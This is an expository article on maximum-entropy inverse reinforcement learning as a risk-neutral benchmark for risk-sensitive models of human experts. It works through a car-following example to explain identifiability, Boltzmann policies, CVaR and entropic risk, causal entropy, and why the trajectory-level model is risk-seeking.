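# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a risk-neutral benchmark for risk-sensitive models of experts

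## What does it mean to infer an expert's costs when outcomes are uncertain?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that searches for a reward, a number that scores how well things are going, that would explain observed behaviour. The behaviour usually comes from recordings of a person who is good at some task, called the expert. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and searches for behaviour that scores highly. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists had been working on a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how the two fields arrived at similar mathematics from separate starting points.

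Instead of inferring an expert's costs, a robot could copy the expert's actions. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* with a robot that must cross a city quickly. If the robot has learned to turn right at a particular intersection, it won't know what to do at one the expert never visited, but if it has inferred that the expert prefers high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a new route. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of takes roughly the second approach for Google Maps. A model with 360 million parameters learned route preferences from 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

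Most methods for inferring an expert's costs assume that the expert judges an uncertain outcome by its average cost. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, one of the most widely used, keeps this assumption but models the expert's choices as partly random. Risk-sensitive methods drop the assumption because people often give a rare disaster more weight than its probability alone would warrant.

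### The pieces of the problem

Suppose a driver is following another car. The state, x, is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the gap and the two cars' speeds. The action, u, is the driver's choice either to stay close or to hang back. The disturbance, w, is a random event outside the driver's control. Here, the car in front brakes hard with probability 0.1 and otherwise carries on. The state, action and disturbance together determine the next state, x′ = f(x, u, w).

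A cost function assigns a number to what happens, and the driver wants that number to be low. Suppose staying close costs 0 if the leader carries on and 10 if the leader brakes, while hanging back costs 2 in lost time either way. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so results about rewards also apply to costs. A policy is a rule that gives the driver's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Demonstrations are recorded sequences of states and actions.

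This is a simplified version of a simulator game that Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) built for *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, in which people had to follow an erratic leader as closely as they could without hitting it. Their formal set-up has the same parts, with a finite list of possible disturbances. They assume that the expert knows the list and f, but not the disturbances' probabilities.

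Over a longer drive, the costs add up to a total, Z, which is a random variable because the disturbances are random. The forward problem is to find a good policy given the costs, while the inverse problem is to infer the costs from the demonstrations.

### Why many cost functions fit the same behaviour

Suppose the driver always stays close, and suppose for the moment that drivers minimise expected cost. Write a for the cost of staying close when nothing happens, b for the cost when the leader brakes, and h for the cost of hanging back. All the recordings then amount to one inequality in three unknowns:

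0.9a + 0.1b ≤ h

The true costs (0, 10, 2) satisfy it, but so do (0, 19, 2), (0, 100, 20) and (5, 5, 5). The last set describes a driver with no preferences.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces the ambiguity to three sources. A constant cost makes every behaviour optimal, multiplying all costs by the same positive number doesn't change what the expert does, and the observed behaviour may be optimal under two cost functions that really are different. Ng and Russell called the problem degeneracy and proposed choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from its rivals. This heuristic picks one candidate but adds no evidence about which is true. Longer recordings of the same driver on the same road would not add any either, because, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*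 (2025) points out, a set of possible rewards remains even when the expert's policy is known exactly.

Rescaling is mostly harmless as long as the expert minimises an average cost. The third source is more serious, because cost functions that agree on one road can disagree on the next. If the leader brakes with probability 0.15, staying close costs 1.5 on average under (0, 10, 2), so the driver should still do it, but it costs 2.85 under (0, 19, 2), so the driver should hang back. An observer who picked the wrong candidate would have predicted the driver's behaviour perfectly on the old road but would get it wrong on the new one.

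The same example suggests a remedy, watching the expert on both roads. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that when an expert's choices are random in the maximum-entropy way, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors (the rate at which later rewards lose weight), determine the reward up to an added constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses which environments to choose when each demonstration is hard to obtain.

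### Why the model has to allow imperfect choices

Suppose the driver meets the same situation ten times, staying close nine times and hanging back once. If the driver is a perfect optimiser, both actions must be optimal, so the inequality above becomes an equality and the observer has to conclude that the driver is exactly indifferent. A single lapse of attention would then rule out the true costs (0, 10, 2), so assuming perfect optimisation is not a sensible way to read human data.

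Rawat and Rust note that in a standard decision problem one action is almost always strictly best, so the optimal policy is deterministic, while the policies researchers estimate from data are nearly always mixed. Economists usually explain this by saying that the expert sees things the observer does not. A driver who hung back, for example, may have been responding optimally to glare or to a child in the back seat. The other explanation is that people make mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, list limited skill, limited resources and corrupted data as reasons why demonstrations fall short of the optimum.

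Kim and colleagues deal with this without any theory of how mistakes arise. They set a limit ε on how far the expert falls short, and keep every reward under which the observed behaviour is within ε of the best possible. Under the true costs, nine close and one back averages 1.1 per occasion against an optimum of 1, so any limit of 0.1 or more keeps the true costs in the set. The drawback is that someone has to supply ε.

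It is more common to assign probabilities to the expert's mistakes. A rule like this, which links costs to behaviour, is a behavioural model. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most algorithms assume some kind of noisy optimality, in which the expert usually does the best thing and sometimes doesn't. The usual choice is the Boltzmann policy, under which an action's probability falls exponentially with its cost. Skalse and Abate say that all of these models are wrong about people to some degree, and they worry that a small error in the model could cause a large error in the inferred reward. They think people violate several standard assumptions, including risk neutrality.

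A behavioural model therefore contains two separate claims, one about how reliably the expert picks the action that scores best and one about how the expert scores an action whose outcome is uncertain. Risk measures are part of the second claim.

### Three ways to score a gamble

A risk measure, ρ, is a function that turns a random cost, Z, into a single number. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, illustrate this with a fictional agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the costs, and ρ(Z) is the size of the deposit. A relaxed agency asks for the expected cost, while a very nervous one asks for the worst possible cost. Majumdar and Pavone remark that an autonomous car as cautious as the nervous agency would never drive.

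The driver's expected cost of staying close is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, while hanging back has a cost of 2. A risk-neutral driver, who compares only expected costs, prefers to stay close.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, lies between the expectation and the worst case. CVaR at level α is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so α = 1 gives back the expectation and a small α concentrates on disasters. At α = 0.2 the worst fifth of outcomes consists of the 0.1 in which the leader brakes, plus another 0.1 that has to come out of the 0.9 in which nothing happens:

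(0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.2 = 5

Staying close now scores 5 and hanging back scores 2, so the driver prefers to hang back, even though the road and the costs haven't changed. The preference switches at α = 0.5, where both options score 2.

Splitting the 0.9 looks like a technicality but the answer depends on it. Textbooks often define CVaR as the average cost given that the cost reaches a certain quantile, which is correct for continuous distributions. Here the relevant quantile is 0. Averaging over all costs of at least 0 gives 1, and averaging over costs strictly above 0 gives 10. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, show that the general definition is a weighted average of the quantile and the mean of the costs beyond it, and in this example the weights are one half each. (Their α is 1 minus the α used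 here.) Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, use an equivalent formula that handles the splitting automatically:

CVaR(Z) = minimum over ν of { ν + (1/α) E[max(Z − ν, 0)] }

For the driver the minimum falls at ν = 0 and equals 5.

Entropic risk reaches a similar end by another route. It inflates large costs exponentially, takes the average, and then undoes the inflation:

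ρ(Z) = (1/η) log E[exp(ηZ)]

Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, state that it approaches the expectation as η falls to 0 and the worst case as η goes to infinity. A negative η describes someone who likes risk.

| How the driver scores risk | Staying close | Hanging back | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic, η = −0.1 | 0.65 | 2 | stay close |
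| Expectation | 1 | 2 | stay close |
| Entropic, η = 0.1 | 1.59 | 2 | stay close |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 5 | 2 | hang back |
| Entropic, η = 0.5 | 5.51 | 2 | hang back |
| Worst case | 10 | 2 | hang back |

The choice of row matters a good deal when inferring costs. Suppose an observer knows that hanging back costs 2 and that staying close costs nothing if the leader carries on, and then sees the driver hang back. An observer who assumes the driver minimizes expected cost must conclude that the braking outcome costs at least 20, while one who assumes the driver minimizes CVaR at 0.2 need only conclude that it costs at least 4.

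### Coherence and the risk envelope

There are endless functions from random costs to numbers, and many of them behave badly. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk ought to have, and called a measure with all four coherent. For any random costs Z and Z′:

- Monotonicity: if Z ≤ Z′ whatever the disturbance, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). An option that never costs more is never riskier.
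- Translation invariance: ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a for any constant a. A toll that the driver pays in every case adds exactly the toll.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for any λ ≥ 0. Switching from euros to cents multiplies the risk by 100 and does nothing else.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Taking on two risks together is no worse than the sum of taking each alone, since one may go well when the other goes badly.

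The expectation, the worst case and CVaR pass all four, but some popular alternatives do not. The mean plus four standard deviations breaks monotonicity because it gives staying close a score of 13, more than a certain cost of 10, even though staying close never costs more than 10. Value-at-risk, a quantile that banks long relied on, breaks subadditivity. At a level of 15%, it scores one stretch of road behind the leader at 0, because the chance of a cost above 0 is only 10%. Over two independent stretches, the chance of at least one braking is 19%, so the score rises to 10, which is more than the sum of the two separate scores.

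Entropic risk with a positive η fails the last two properties. If every cost in the example doubles and η stays at 0.1, hanging back costs 4 and the score for staying close rises from 1.59 to 4.94. The driver now prefers to hang back, although the relative costs are the same. The parameter η therefore has units, and its value can't be interpreted until the scale of the costs is fixed. Singh and colleagues raise a related objection, taken from the economist Matthew Rabin, that a little aversion to moderate risks forces an implausible aversion to large ones. If the braking outcome costs 100 instead of the original 10, the expected cost is 10, but the score at η = 0.1 is 77.

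The case for coherence is not settled. Even in finance, Föllmer and Weber question positive homogeneity, because it makes an acceptable position acceptable at any size. They work mainly with the wider class of convex risk measures, which includes entropic risk. The axioms are also being used here for a different purpose. Majumdar and Pavone defend them as standards that a sensible robot should meet, but Singh and colleagues use them to describe people, who may not behave sensibly.

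What coherence buys is a theorem. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, a risk measure is coherent exactly when there is a closed, convex set Q of probability distributions such that, for every random cost Z,

ρ(Z) = maximum over q in Q of E_q[Z]

where E_q is the expectation under q. A coherent risk measure is thus always a worst-case expectation, and Tamar and colleagues call the set Q the risk envelope. For the expectation, Q contains only the true distribution. For CVaR at level α, it contains every distribution that multiplies the true probability of each outcome by at most 1/α. With α = 0.2 the multiplier can be as high as 5, so the probability that the leader brakes can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The worst case is 0.5, and 0.5 × 10 is the 5 computed above.

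The envelope also covers a second way in which people depart from the average. In Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Offered $10 for drawing red, most people choose the first urn. Offered $10 for drawing black instead, they choose the first urn again. No single belief about the second urn justifies both choices, and changing how much the $10 is worth to them does not help, because the inconsistency is in the probabilities. A person who considers a range of mixtures around one half, and judges each bet by the least favourable one, will make both choices. Singh and colleagues count it as an advantage that one envelope covers both the dislike of known risks and the dislike of unknown probabilities. However, an observer cannot tell the two apart from the score alone. For example, a driver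 who uses CVaR at 0.2 scores staying close at 5, and so does a risk-neutral driver who believes that the leader brakes half the time.

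## How does the maximum-entropy model turn costs into a random expert?

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning scores each action by its expected future cost and turns the scores into a Boltzmann policy. Brian Ziebart and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University derived the model in 2008 for a world without disturbances and extended it in 2010 to include them. The 2010 version is the risk-neutral benchmark, but most of its parts are easier to understand in the 2008 version.

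### Matching the expert's averages

Suppose that nothing is random except the expert's choices. A starting state and a list of actions then fix the whole trajectory, τ. The observer summarises each trajectory by a few numbers called features, F(τ), such as the miles of motorway or the number of left turns, and assumes that the cost is a weighted sum of them:

C(τ) = θ · F(τ)

The observer doesn't know the weights, θ. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed in 2004 that the observer should look for behaviour whose average features equal the expert's. Because the cost is linear in the features, such behaviour has the same average cost as the expert's, whatever the weights are. An imitator can therefore do as well as the expert by the expert's own standards without knowing θ.

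Many kinds of behaviour can match the same feature averages. Suppose three routes across a town have 0, 1 and 2 left turns, and drivers average half a left turn per trip. They may be splitting their trips equally between the routes with 0 and 1 turns, or they may be taking the route with no turns three times out of four and the route with 2 turns the rest of the time. At a cost of 1 per turn, both patterns have an average cost of 0.5, but the second is riskier, with a CVaR at 0.2 of 2 rather than 1. Feature matching guarantees only that the imitator's average cost matches the expert's, so the method already favours averages before anyone has modelled the expert.

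Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among the matching distributions with a principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes had put forward in 1957. The entropy of a distribution P is

H(P) = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

Entropy is 0 when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Jaynes's principle is to take the distribution with the most entropy among those that fit the known facts, since any other would contain a preference that the facts don't support. The two patterns above have entropies of 0.69 and 0.56. The distribution with the most entropy that still fits the facts gives the three routes probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, and its entropy is 0.90.

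### The Boltzmann distribution over trajectories

Those probabilities come from a constrained maximisation. Write F̄ for the expert's average features. The observer maximises H(P) subject to two constraints, that the model's average features equal F̄ and that the probabilities sum to 1. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a price to each constraint, here θ for the features and μ for the total probability:

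L = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) − θ · (Σ P(τ)F(τ) − F̄) − μ (Σ P(τ) − 1)

At the maximum the derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 − θ · F(τ) − μ = 0

Solving for P(τ), and choosing μ so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

P(τ) = exp(−θ · F(τ)) / K(θ), where K(θ) = Σ exp(−θ · F(τ))

This is a Boltzmann distribution in which θ · F(τ) acts as the cost. The Lagrange multipliers on the constraints serve as the cost weights, so θ denotes both. The derivation did not assume that drivers dislike left turns. In the example, the weight is 0.83 per left turn, so each extra one multiplies a route's probability by exp(−0.83), or about 0.43. Routes with equal costs get equal probabilities.

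To find θ, the observer puts this P back into L and minimises what remains:

log K(θ) + θ · F̄

The same expression is the average of −log P(τ) over the demonstrations, so matching features with maximum entropy is the same as maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient is F̄ minus the model's average features. At θ = 0 the three routes are equally likely and the model averages 1 left turn against the drivers' 0.5, so the observer should raise the weight until the two averages agree, at θ = 0.83. The second derivative is the features' covariance matrix, which is always positive semidefinite. The problem is therefore convex, and an observer who follows the gradient can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

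In practice K(θ) has far too many terms to add up, because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues computed it backwards from the end instead. If K(x) is the sum over all trajectories that start at x, then K(x) is the sum over actions of exp(−c(x, u)) K(x′). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides, with V(x) = −log K(x), gives

V(x) = softmin over u of [c(x, u) + V(x′)]

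The softmin of f is −log Σ exp(−f), a smooth approximation of the minimum, and V is called the soft value. This recursion is the ordinary planning recursion with the minimum replaced by a softmin. A forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each state, and these visit counts determine the model's average features.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. They treated Pittsburgh's roads as a deterministic problem with over 300,000 road segments as states, and described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They fitted the model on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations.

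| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips matched to at least 90% | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Boltzmann on best future cost | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Cheapest route under the Boltzmann model's costs | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The maximum-margin model is fitted by looking for costs that make the real route better than every rival by a clear gap. The "Boltzmann on best future cost" model has a random driver, as the maximum-entropy model does, but it scores each turning by the cheapest route that follows it. This difference matters when turnings lead to different numbers of routes. Suppose three routes from A to B cost the same, and two of them share their first road. Scoring by the cheapest continuation makes the two first roads equally likely,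 so the lone route gets 50% and the others get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third, because in the soft recursion the shared road's soft value is log 2 lower than the cost of either of its two equal continuations.

The maximum-entropy model improves the shared distance of predicted routes by only about one percentage point over its nearest rival. Its gain in probability is larger, since a difference of 1.06, if the logarithms are natural, means that it gave the typical held-out trip nearly three times as much probability as the Boltzmann model did. Better information improved the route predictions more than the better choice rule did. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues report in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that adding the time of day, accidents and congestion raised the shared distance to 82.6%.

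### Adding disturbances

If the car in front brakes at random, a trajectory depends on the disturbances as well as on the driver, so the entropy of whole trajectories includes randomness from both. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split that entropy into a sum for the environment's transitions and a sum for the expert's actions. They point out that maximising both creates a bias towards actions with uncertain outcomes. The 2008 paper's extension to random dynamics was an approximation that can make the modelled expert seek risk.

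Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, kept only the part that belongs to the expert. The causal entropy of a policy π is

H(π) = E[ −Σ log π(u_t | x_t) ]

where the sum runs over the stages t. The word "causal" refers to what stands after the bar. Each action depends on what the driver knows when taking it. Ordinary conditional entropy would condition on the full sequence of states, including later ones, so the chance that the driver hangs back could depend on whether the leader is about to brake.

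The observer maximises causal entropy subject to the same constraint as before, that expected features match the expert's, and takes the disturbances' probabilities as given. With the prices θ held fixed, and the constants dropped, the Lagrangian reduces to a planning problem. The expert minimises

E[ Σ c(x_t, u_t, w_t) ] − H(π)

the expected total cost minus the causal entropy. An expert of this kind will accept a slightly higher average cost in exchange for more varied behaviour.

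One identity solves the problem. For any list of costs f(u),

softmin f = minimum over π of { Σ π(u) f(u) − H(π) }

To see why, let S be the softmin and let p(u) = exp(S − f(u)). The definition of S makes these numbers sum to 1, so p is a probability distribution, and f(u) = S − log p(u). Substituting this for f in the braces gives

S + Σ π(u) log [π(u) / p(u)]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when π = p. The minimum is therefore S, and the policy exp(S − f(u)) reaches it.

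At the final stage the expert faces exactly this problem, with f(u) equal to the expected cost of each action. One stage earlier the problem has the same form, except that each action's cost now includes the soft value of the state it leads to. Working backwards from V = 0 after the last stage gives the risk-neutral model:

Q(x, u) = E[ c(x, u, w) + V(x′) ]

V(x) = softmin over u of Q(x, u)

π(u | x) = exp(V(x) − Q(x, u))

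If the immediate cost doesn't depend on the disturbance, the top line becomes c(x, u) + E[V(x′)], which is the 2010 paper's form with the sign reversed. Disturbances enter only in the top line, through an ordinary expectation.

For the driver behind the erratic leader, staying close has an expected cost of 1 and hanging back costs 2. With a single decision to make, the probability of staying close is

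exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−2)) = 0.731

The soft value is 0.69, which is lower than the cost of either action because the identity subtracts the entropy of the choice (0.58) from this driver's average cost (1.27).

A second decision shows how the recursion works. Suppose the driver faces the same choice again, but can only hang back after a near miss. The soft value of the next stage is then 0.69 if all goes well and 2 after a near miss. Staying close now scores 1 + 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.82, hanging back scores 2 + 0.69 = 2.69, and the probability of staying close drops to 0.704. The driver is a little more careful because a near miss leaves fewer choices. This is not risk aversion, since the scores simply average over the possible outcomes.

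Skalse and Abate distinguish this policy from the one they call Boltzmann-rational, which applies the same exponential rule to ordinary future costs, computed as if the expert will choose perfectly from the next stage onwards. The two policies are the same when there is only one decision. On the two-stage drive, the Boltzmann-rational driver stays close with probability 0.711, so the difference is small here, though it can grow with more decisions.

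In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues gave another justification for the model, one that doesn't depend on how experts think. They proved that, among all predictors that use only what has happened so far, the causal-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss over all experts who match the observed feature averages. Log-loss is the average negative log of the probability given to what happened. The theorem gives an observer who trusts only the averages a reason to use the model for prediction, but it doesn't show that the fitted weights are correct.

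They also tried the model on a simulated helicopter with random dynamics. They made five flawed demonstrations of hovering by adding noise to an optimal controller, inferred costs from them, and flew the controller that was optimal for the inferred costs. This controller did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true costs, whereas a maximum-margin method did poorly because no single cost function makes flawed flights optimal. But the simulator had linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, where the noise only adds a constant to the value and leaves the optimal controller unchanged. The taxi study had no disturbances, so neither experiment could have shown whether an expert was averse to risk.

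### Where the randomness comes from, and what β does

The same probabilities follow from the economists' model, in which the driver chooses optimally but sees things the observer does not. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) describes the matching version, in which each action has a hidden benefit drawn afresh at every stage from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. Averaging over the hidden benefits gives exactly the exponential rule above, with a probability of 0.731 for staying close. Rawat and Rust trace this model to work by Daniel McFadden in 1973 and by Rust himself in 1987.

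The randomness can also be explained by a limit on effort. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises a result by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun that the Boltzmann policy is the best possible for a decision maker who starts out indifferent between the actions and has limited energy for finding out which are good.

In this account the energy budget is the inverse temperature, β, which multiplies the costs inside the exponential:

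π(u | x) = exp(−β Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(−β Q(x, u′))

The recursion has the same form, with V = (1/β) softmin(βQ). *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) notes that β = 0 gives uniform choice and β = ∞ gives optimal choice. For the single decision, the probability of staying close is 0.525 at β = 0.1, 0.731 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 5. The driver who stayed close nine times out of ten fits β = log 9, about 2.2. The one lapse, which ruled out the true costs under perfect optimisation, only lowers the estimate of β here.

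However, the observer can learn β only if the scale of the costs is known. Multiplying every cost by 10 and dividing β by 10 leaves each product βQ unchanged, and so leaves the behaviour unchanged. Costs of (0, 10, 2) with β = 1 and costs of (0, 100, 20) with β = 0.1 both give a 0.731 probability of staying close. van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting β to 1 and reading the costs in those units. The size of the fitted costs then reflects the driver's reliability. With β = 1, a driver with costs of (0, 100, 20) would stay close more than 99.99% of the time. Comparing fitted costs between two people can therefore mislead, because the person with the larger costs may care more or may only be more consistent.

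The probabilities from the exponential rule also depend on how the observer divides up the actions. Suppose the observer lists hanging back in the left lane and hanging back in the right lane as separate actions, each with a cost of 2. The probability of staying close falls from 0.731 to 0.576, although neither the road nor the driver's costs have changed. With human data, the observer has to choose how to list the actions, and the effect of that choice can look like a preference.

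### Two objectives that agree on average

With deterministic dynamics, matching features and maximising likelihood were the same calculation. Random dynamics separate them, because the features in a set of demonstrations depend partly on luck. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far apart they are. (Their β is a temperature, the inverse of the β used here.)

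Feature matching leads to what they call the min-max objective. In terms of costs, and with β = 1, the loss for one demonstration is the cost the expert actually incurred minus the soft value of the starting state. The likelihood loss is the sum of −log π(u | x), which equals Q − V at each stage. Adding up the stages gives

likelihood loss = min-max loss + Σ [ Q(x_t, u_t) − c_t − V(x_{t+1}) ]

The last sum adds up the differences between what the expert could expect at each stage and what then happened. It averages to zero over the disturbances, so with unlimited data the two objectives have the same solution. With deterministic dynamics, it is zero on every trajectory.

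For one drive in which the driver stays close, the likelihood loss is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 whether or not the leader brakes. The min-max loss is 9.31 if the leader brakes and −0.69 if not, which averages 0.31 because braking has probability 0.1. The two methods would therefore give different weights if an observer had only a few recordings and the leader braked in an unrepresentative share of them. Likelihood looks like the better choice, since luck unrelated to the driver's decisions doesn't affect it.

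The likelihood loss need not be convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this with a two-stage example. An agent can go to place 2 for certain or take an even gamble between place 1 and place 2, and on arrival can accept or decline an offer. Declining has no effect, and accepting saves an amount that depends on the place. The data consist of one trajectory, in which the agent gambled, arrived at place 2 and accepted. If the savings at places 1 and 2 are 2 and 4, the loss is 1.29. If they are −4 and 2, it is 1.48. At the midpoint, where they are −1 and 3, the loss is 1.64. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The min-max loss, by contrast, is convex whatever the dynamics.

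Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound the error of the min-max estimate when the cost is linear in a fixed list of features and the demonstrations can distinguish the weights. The squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error. This measure counts an error in the weights more heavily the more it would change behaviour. Earlier bounds on the imitation error shrank only as 1/√n. When the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct, no estimator can beat the new rate by more than logarithmic factors. When the dynamics are random, the min-max method may need more data than necessary, and it is not known whether any method can be both as accurate as possible and fast to compute. Any comparison of risk-neutral and risk-sensitive experts falls in this unsolved case, because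 risk matters only when the dynamics are random.

These guarantees don't require the expert to follow the model. If the expert is averse to risk, more demonstrations bring the estimate closer to the weights whose risk-neutral behaviour best resembles the expert's, but those weights may be far from the expert's real costs.

### Costs without a fixed list of features

A linear cost is a strong assumption when nobody knows which features matter. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) avoid it by first estimating the expert's policy directly from one long recording and then deriving a cost from it. The second step is possible because, at β = 1, −log π(u | x) is a cost that reproduces the policy. For the driver, it gives 0.31 for staying close and 1.31 for hanging back, which differ by 1, as the true expected costs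 do. Many other costs reproduce the policy equally well, so the paper uses a least-squares rule to select one.

With this freedom, the error shrinks more slowly, at a rate that depends on d, the number of quantities that describe the state, and s, the smoothness of the expert's future costs. Up to logarithmic factors, the squared error shrinks like N to the power −2s/(d + 2s), where N is the number of recorded decisions. When s = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as many decisions if two numbers describe the state, and about 11 times as many if ten do. Belomestny and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same power of N for a closely related family of costs, so a better estimator is unlikely to help much. Researchers who study people in a simulator for an hour or two will usually have to choose features by hand.

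van der Laan and colleagues use the same cost, −log π, for a different purpose. They show that it gives the right difference in value between any two policies, measured in the expert's own costs, even when the data leave the costs themselves undetermined. From this they build confidence intervals for questions such as how well the expert would do after losing one of the available actions. Earlier methods with valid intervals needed the cost to follow a formula with a fixed number of parameters, and this one does not. But the intervals cover sampling error only. They take the soft recursion, with its ordinary expectation over disturbances, as given, so for a risk-averse driver a large data set could produce a narrow interval around the wrong answer.

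## Is the maximum-entropy model really risk-neutral?

The causal-entropy model is risk-neutral because its recursion takes an ordinary expectation over the disturbances. The trajectory-level model gives the same policy when the environment is deterministic, but with disturbances it describes a risk-seeking expert. Both are called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, so a researcher who wants a risk-neutral benchmark has to check which one their software implements.

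### Why the trajectory-level model is risk-seeking

The obvious way to add disturbances to the 2008 model is to multiply each trajectory's Boltzmann weight by the probability of the disturbances along it:

P(τ) ∝ p(w₁) p(w₂) ⋯ exp(−C(τ))

Adding up these weights backwards from the last stage gives a recursion much like the risk-neutral one. The soft value is still the softmin of the action scores, but the scores are now

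Q(x, u) = −log E[ exp(−c(x, u, w) − V(x′)) ]

If the immediate cost doesn't depend on the disturbance, this is c(x, u) − log E[exp(−V(x′))]. Either way, it is the entropic risk of the future cost with η = −1.

For the driver behind the erratic leader, staying close now scores −log(0.9 + 0.1 exp(−10)) = 0.105 instead of the risk-neutral score of 1. Hanging back still scores 2, so the probability of staying close rises from 0.731 to 0.869. If the driver stays close, the leader's chance of braking under the model is 0.1 exp(−10) / 0.9, or about 5 in a million, although the true chance is 1 in 10.

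Gleave and Toyer describe this as paying a "log cost" to choose the outcome. Here the log cost is −log 0.9, which accounts for all of the 0.105. It depends on how unlikely the good outcome is, and hardly at all on how bad the alternative would be. In their example, an agent can reach a goal by a safe path in two steps or try a shortcut, which reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state with a reward of −100. The model acts as if it could choose to reach the goal for a log cost of log 2, about 0.69. It therefore prefers the shortcut whenever arriving a step sooner is worth more than that, even though the safe path is always better on average.

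Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the same recursion another way. He attaches a binary variable to each stage, marking it as optimal with probability exp(−c), and defines the policy as the probability of each action given that every remaining stage is optimal. But a good outcome is evidence of luck as well as good choices. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) explains that the calculation therefore doesn't force the next state to keep its true probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the resulting optimism an artefact of exact inference.

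The error also affects planning. On the two-stage drive, the risk-neutral probability of staying close fell to 0.704 because of the chance of a near miss. The trajectory-level probability stays at 0.869 because the model gives the near miss almost no probability.

### What this does to inferred costs

Suppose a risk-neutral driver with the true costs (0, 10, 2) makes many single-decision drives. The driver stays close on 73.1% of them, and the leader brakes on a tenth of those. An observer fits the trajectory-level model to the whole record, with a free cost for each of the three outcomes. Any difference in cost between braking and not braking would move the modelled braking rate away from 1 in 10, so the best-fitting costs are (1, 1, 2), up to a constant added to all three. The observer concludes that the driver doesn't mind the leader braking.

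Those costs predict the driver's choices correctly on this road. If the chance of braking rose to 0.15, they would still predict that the driver stays close 73.1% of the time, when the true figure would be 62%.

The model still fails when it is fitted to the actions alone. Suppose the observer knows that hanging back costs 2 and uneventful following costs 0. The modelled probability of staying close is then at least 0.869 for any braking cost, so the model can't reproduce the driver's 0.731.

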